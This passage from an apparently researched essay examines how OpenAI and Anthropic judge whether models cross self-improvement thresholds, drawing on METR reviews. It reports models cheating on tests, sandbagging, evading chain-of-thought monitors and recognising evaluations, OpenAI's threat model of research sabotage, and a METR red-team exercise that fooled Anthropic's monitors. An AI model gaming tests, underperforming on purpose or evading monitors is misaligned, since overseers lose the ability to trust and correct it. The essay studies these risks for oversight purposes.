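
The gap between Astra and Sol depends on the measure. thezvi calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and says that several tests showed substantial differences between the two models. But on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, the gap was very small. OpenAI also reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from Cognition.

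Sol also cost about a fifth as much as Astra on that coding test. A research team with a fixed budget for agents could therefore run about five times as many copies of Sol on such work. Five copies wouldn't be five times as useful as one, but they might well speed up the team more than one copy of Astra. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol as their default model for technical and non-technical work. So a model below the line could be speeding up research more than the one above it.

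The split rating can still be reasonable, because someone has to decide which models need the tightest protection, and Astra may be able to do research tasks that no number of Sols could. But OpenAI rates each model separately, while its researchers can use several together, and the combined effect determines how fast the next model arrives.

Few outside organisations seem to check the rating. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities and its tendency to sandbag, but not its ability to improve AI. thezvi likewise names outside testers of GPT-6.2 for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. The lack of outside testing is easier to excuse for a test of uplift, because outsiders can't observe OpenAI's researchers at work, although METR's access to Anthropic suggests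 that a company could let them.

### The safeguards that followed

OpenAI worries most that models doing research could corrupt it. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes a model that alters test results, produces bad training data, plants weaknesses in research software or misleads researchers about an experiment. Any of these could look like ordinary work, and if nobody notices, the damage can end up in the next model or in the safety tests OpenAI uses to judge it. OpenAI also considers the risk that research agents obtain passwords or copies of a model and use them without permission.

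OpenAI has responded by watching its models more closely for misaligned behaviour and by containing them better during training and testing. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates their work from the underlying computers, and has its strongest models try to break out. It monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

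These measures go well beyond the security that a High rating for self-improvement requires. OpenAI would probably have adopted most of them without that rating, since it had already strengthened its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face and its first Critical rating in cybersecurity. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

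Monitoring also depends on models revealing what they are doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. thezvi thinks monitors can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape for now, especially when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But he doesn't expect OpenAI's safeguards to be enough "if it mattered most".

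### What Critical would still require

To reach the Critical threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to be a superhuman research scientist or enable a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In September, OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement, which it hasn't reached, shouldn't be a goal until developers know how to do it safely, according to Arab 48's *"أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

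A fivefold pace is far beyond anything METR found at Anthropic. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make a laboratory's staff about 5 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, and about 34 times as fast to reach a fivefold pace. These numbers are rough, but OpenAI's threshold is clearly much higher than Anthropic's.

Even if AI did all of the research, long training runs could keep a laboratory from producing a new generation of models every four weeks. OpenAI would then have to rely on the early sign, the superhuman research scientist.

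*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI hasn't defined what would count as a superhuman scientist. AI already beats people at some narrow research tasks, such as speeding up code, and OpenAI doesn't say how many more it would have to master. A model might design experiments better than any human but still be mediocre at choosing research questions. If that model counts as superhuman, development has to stop, so OpenAI should decide whether it does before it has one.

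The halt may be short. OpenAI's rule for Critical cybersecurity has the same wording. In August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might be at that level, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided for itself which safeguards were enough to continue, and by mid-November it had released two more models at the same level.

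## What does a test result just below the line tell us?

A company that judges a model to be below a safety threshold can use it with lighter safeguards. The usual justification is an *inability argument*, the claim that a model is safe to use because it isn't capable enough to cause the harm.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require predicting how the model would behave. If a model can't write working attack software, we don't have to answer the much harder questions of whether it would refuse to or whether a monitor would catch it trying. A rough look was enough to judge early models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Nobody needed a careful test to know that it couldn't run a research programme.

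Close to a threshold, an inability argument needs a lot more:

- The test has to track the capability that would cause the harm.
- The model has to show in the test everything it could do in use.
- The gap between the result and the line has to be larger than the error in the measurement.
- The result has to stay true for as long as the model is in use.

When a test result falls just below a limit, the true value may still be above it, and the result can go out of date. A lorry that weighs 9.8 tonnes on a scale accurate to half a tonne may be too heavy for a ten-tonne bridge, and if the driver picks up more cargo, the old weight no longer applies. Anthropic's models came about that close to its threshold for automated AI research in 2026, and its public documents show how convincing the argument that they were below it remained.

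### The right answer, weakly supported

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field, not just AI. METR reviewed the claim and found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support it.

Some of that evidence came from the staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

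A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 14% of the whole staff might still say yes. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if everyone misjudged the model in the same way.

METR's other main objection was to the reasoning behind Anthropic's claim that its models couldn't automate R&D. METR thought the reasoning left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research a lot before it can do all of it. A test of whether a model can replace researchers doesn't measure that danger, so even a perfect survey on replacement would not have settled the question.

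METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. But by the time of the review, METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field.

Reaching the right conclusion for weak reasons is a problem when the next model is better, because the company may use the same reasoning again. Public experience with the model, which later supported the conclusion, comes only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model. If only the company's staff use a model, there is no public experience with it.

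### Several answers about one threshold

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated. The blog treats this rating as unchanged since February, although METR quoted the February claim as "very low".

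Once its task tests were saturated, Anthropic relied more on estimates of its own pace. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). These estimates at least addressed METR's objection about acceleration before full automation. But a company's pace is harder to measure than a model's score on a set of tasks.

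According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic doubles its pace of progress. The newsletter lists a bot as co-author, but it quotes Anthropic's documents directly.

The 2024 version of the policy used the average pace of 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. The current one compares progress with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The doubling can still be either expected or observed.

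On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report alongside its wider assessment of Anthropic's pace. METR calculated 1.97x from the private report's figures and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Both judgements can be true because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can cross well before its models could cause a catastrophe.

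The documents use different measures and cover different periods, so the figures can look more contradictory than they are.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Claim | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report | Very low risk | Whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate R&D and cause a catastrophe |
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Low risk, acceleration below 2x | Anthropic's models and pace up to 15 July |
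| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x | Pace of progress |
| Before 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | Pace on the capabilities index, without the newest internal models |
| 2 November | Amended share-offering filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | The company's pace |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | 1.97x, crossing plausible | Anthropic's pace up to 15 July |
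| 5 November | METR's wider assessment | About 2x | Pace on well-specified tasks by October |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | Threshold not met, but uncertain | One model |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Threshold met | Expected future models and the company's overall pace |

The last two statements came a day apart. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't think this model had met the threshold, and that the model didn't seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. In the filing, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Both can be true, as Zinner points out, but anyone who read only the system card would have thought Anthropic was still below the line.

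Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic disclosed the determination in a prospectus amendment that also set the price range for an offering of up to $64.4 billion in shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, which may have encouraged the disclosure. Most AI developers aren't about to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can't count on learning about a crossed threshold this way.

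Anthropic has since activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Techkoll article is AI-written and relies on the report's headline and introduction, so it does not specify which safeguards were involved.

### How far is 1.9 from 2?

METR's 1.9x estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Whether that puts Anthropic below the line depends on which quantity has to double.

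If AI has to produce the whole doubling, a pace of 1.9x is below the line. That pace is a gain of 0.9 over the old one, and AI's 80% share of the gain is 0.72, so the acceleration due to AI is about 1.7x. Anthropic's total acceleration would have to be 2.25x for AI's part to reach 2x.

A stricter reading compares the current pace with what it would be today without AI. The other 20% of the gain would have happened anyway, so the pace without AI would be 1.18x. The current pace of 1.9x is about 1.6 times that. Total acceleration would have to reach nearly 2.7x for AI to double the pace under this reading.

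The wording that Zinner quotes seems less demanding than either of these readings. It requires the pace to double and AI to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, it easily meets the second condition, so the full 1.9x should be compared with 2x. The policy also mentions the pace expected without AI, which could support the stricter reading. But the separate condition about AI's share would be odd if the comparison had already removed every other cause.

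| What has to double | Best estimate | Range from METR's interval | Rough chance of being above 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pace, with AI as a substantial cause | 1.9x | 1.5x to 2.8x | 40% |
| Old pace plus the gain caused by AI | 1.7x | 1.4x to 2.4x | 20% |
| Pace compared with today's pace without AI | 1.6x | 1.4x to 2.1x | 4% |

The chances in the last column assume that METR's interval is a range of probabilities and that AI's share is exactly 80%. They are much less certain than they look, because METR calls the 80% very uncertain and the interval covers only statistical noise. But all three ranges include 2x, so Anthropic can't rule out a doubling at the usual 95% standard under any of the readings.

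The baseline matters too, because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress without AI. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20% faster than the average METR used, the 1.9x becomes about 1.6x. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's data and still place Anthropic well below the line.

A measurement can still support an inability argument if it is far enough below the line. The top of METR's interval is about 1.5 times its best estimate. With errors of that size, the estimate would have to be below about 1.35x for the whole interval to stay under 2x. Anthropic's September estimate of at least 1.5x was already too high, unless its errors were much smaller than METR's. The 1.97x that METR calculated for the August report is only 1.5% below the line, and no one can claim to measure a company's rate of progress nearly that precisely.

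Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence differently from the researchers who in July leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. thezvi quotes her as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed it. Cotra describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, so this is her interpretation, not METR's official finding.

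Cotra and the other researchers may not disagree much. The others judged Anthropic's position on 15 July, while she wrote in November with evidence that ran into October. A company that was just below the line in July could easily have crossed it by then. For example, if its acceleration was 1.8x in mid-July and rose by 0.1 a month, it would have reached 2x in mid-September.

METR published its review of the August report sixteen weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would improve as much in that time as they used to in about seven months. According to The Indian Express, the company also finished training Models 3 and 4 in that time. The review helps readers judge whether Anthropic assessed its July models correctly, but by November the company needed an assessment of its newer ones.

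### One model, three scores

Measuring a single model can be as uncertain as estimating a company's pace, which combines many models and tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

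The estimate is lowest if the model's successes from cheating count as failures, and highest, at about 25 times that figure, if they count as successes. If a developer had drawn a line at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol could have been far below or far above it, depending on how cheating is counted.

If a model copies the answer, counting the attempt as a failure could hide a real ability, since the model might also have been able to work it out, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. The best solution is to fix the loophole and run the task again, but that takes time, and the model may find another loophole. METR has also caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information to cheat on hard tests, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

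Estimates also become less certain when a model solves most of the test. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. According to Lee, this made it difficult to set an upper limit on the model's ability. An inability argument depends on that upper limit, so it is weaker when a model solves most of the test.

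In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's test results tell us almost nothing about whether AI could soon replace a large share of office workers, because the tasks are much tidier than real jobs. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require a model to use scarce resources efficiently.

His criticism weakens predictions about what AI can do more than claims about what it can't. A model that fails a tidy version of a task will probably fail the messy version too, so failing an easy test can be good evidence of inability. A model that passes may or may not be able to do the real job, so the developer loses its evidence that the model is safe without learning that it is dangerous.

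Without informative tests, a company may fall back on asking its staff, which went wrong in February. wunan's post quotes a thread about a system card that showed nearly saturated tests and a median self-reported uplift of 2x among the heaviest users. The thread's author thought the card contained very little evidence against an imminent dramatic acceleration. Someone else in the discussion didn't believe the uplift figures, because developers have overestimated AI's help before. Both reactions are reasonable, and neither supports a confident inability argument.

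### When a model doesn't show its best

A test result also depends on how hard the testers try to get good work out of the model. This effort, which researchers call *elicitation*, includes writing better instructions, providing tools, and giving the model more time to think. When Kirgis and colleagues turned off their agents' extended reasoning, the agents wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers.

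Trying more often can also change the result a lot. Suppose a model solves a research task in 30% of attempts, and its developer has set a line at 50%. The model is well below the line with one attempt, but its chance of success rises to 83% if it gets five independent attempts and a program can pick out a correct one. A laboratory with plenty of chips could easily work this way, and a tester with a small budget might never find out that the model can cross the line.

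Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. If a model scores just below a line, its true ability could then be far below it. But this possibility isn't enough to support an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model lacks the ability.

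Sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, is harder to detect than weak elicitation because better tools or more attempts don't necessarily reveal it. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't sandbagging, and also found many cases of cheating.

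OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions from METR also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A model's written reasoning can also leave out things the model has detected, as Claude Mythos Preview's seems to have done in tests.

If a company can no longer argue that a model is unable to do something harmful, it can try to show that the model wouldn't do it. A model's ability to recognise tests weakens this argument too, because the model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. METR raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, according to the AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

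### How long a result lasts

Even an accurate result can go out of date while the model stays the same. A company might connect the model to new tools, let it run for days instead of hours, or have a thousand copies work together. If the test didn't cover these uses, the result doesn't show that they are safe.

Developers also apply old results to new models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic argued in the summer of 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and that this assessment would also cover future models within a stated scope. Reusing an assessment is sensible for small updates. The August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, and writing one that long for every minor release would leave little time to investigate the models.

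Whether an old test result still applies to a newer model depends on how far below the line the score was. If a model scores 20 on a test with a line at 100, a successor that scores 10% higher is still far below it. If the model scores 95, the same improvement puts its successor over the line. Results near the line therefore need frequent updates, and they also take the longest to check.

### Uses for a near miss

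A result just below a line gives little assurance, but it can be a useful warning. It is a reason for the developer to measure more carefully, with harder tests and more effort to bring out the model's best work. The developer also has reason to prepare now for a model that crosses the line, because the necessary safeguards can take months to build.

A company that waits for proof that it has crossed the line will be late with its preparations, and Anthropic's plans for its own threshold show how much there is to prepare. Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Zinner also lists ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and internal testers who can find more jailbreaks than everyone in the company's established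 bug-bounty programmes combined. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have taken serious steps on security and monitoring by the time it reaches the line.

These safeguards matter more as the inability argument gets weaker, so they need testing too. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, to see whether the company's monitors would catch severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

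That conclusion is reassuring, but it is partly another inability argument. It assumes that a model can't plan an attack without writing the plan down where a monitor can see it. If later models plan more without writing it out, someone will have to repeat the test.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to block help with biological weapons hadn't been running on some contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web reported that this affected 133 million chats. A company that has given up on showing that its models can't cause harm needs to check regularly that its safeguards are switched on.

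Developers can make thresholds more useful by acting well before the estimate reaches them. With errors as large as METR's, a developer that wanted to be confident of staying below 2x would have to start applying the stronger safeguards at an estimate of about 1.35x. This would cause some false alarms, but for measures such as better security and record-keeping, a false alarm means spending money and computing power a few months early. A wide margin is harder to justify if crossing the line means stopping development.

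Forecasts can also give developers more time, and Anthropic relied on them in its November determination. METR's findings partly support that determination, because METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the review and, as Infobae notes, isn't confident in that conclusion.

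Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. Anthropic hasn't said in its filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic could publish the range of acceleration it expects six months from now without revealing any training methods. Readers could then compare the forecast with what happened, and the company would have a track record the next time it forecast that it would be safely below a line.

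Outside reviewers can help with measurements and forecasts, but they need enough access and the freedom to publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosion scenarios who thought METR's public report was "missing too much". Cotra, who is far more worried, also wants much more and better evidence. METR can look at this kind of data only if Anthropic lets it, so its position is much weaker than a bank examiner's.

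Regular access would also shorten the wait. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time, using capability tests, extrapolation, real-world effects and information requested from the companies. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. If these staff can see new test scores as they come in, they could warn of a problem while a model is still in testing, instead of sixteen weeks after the period under review has ended.
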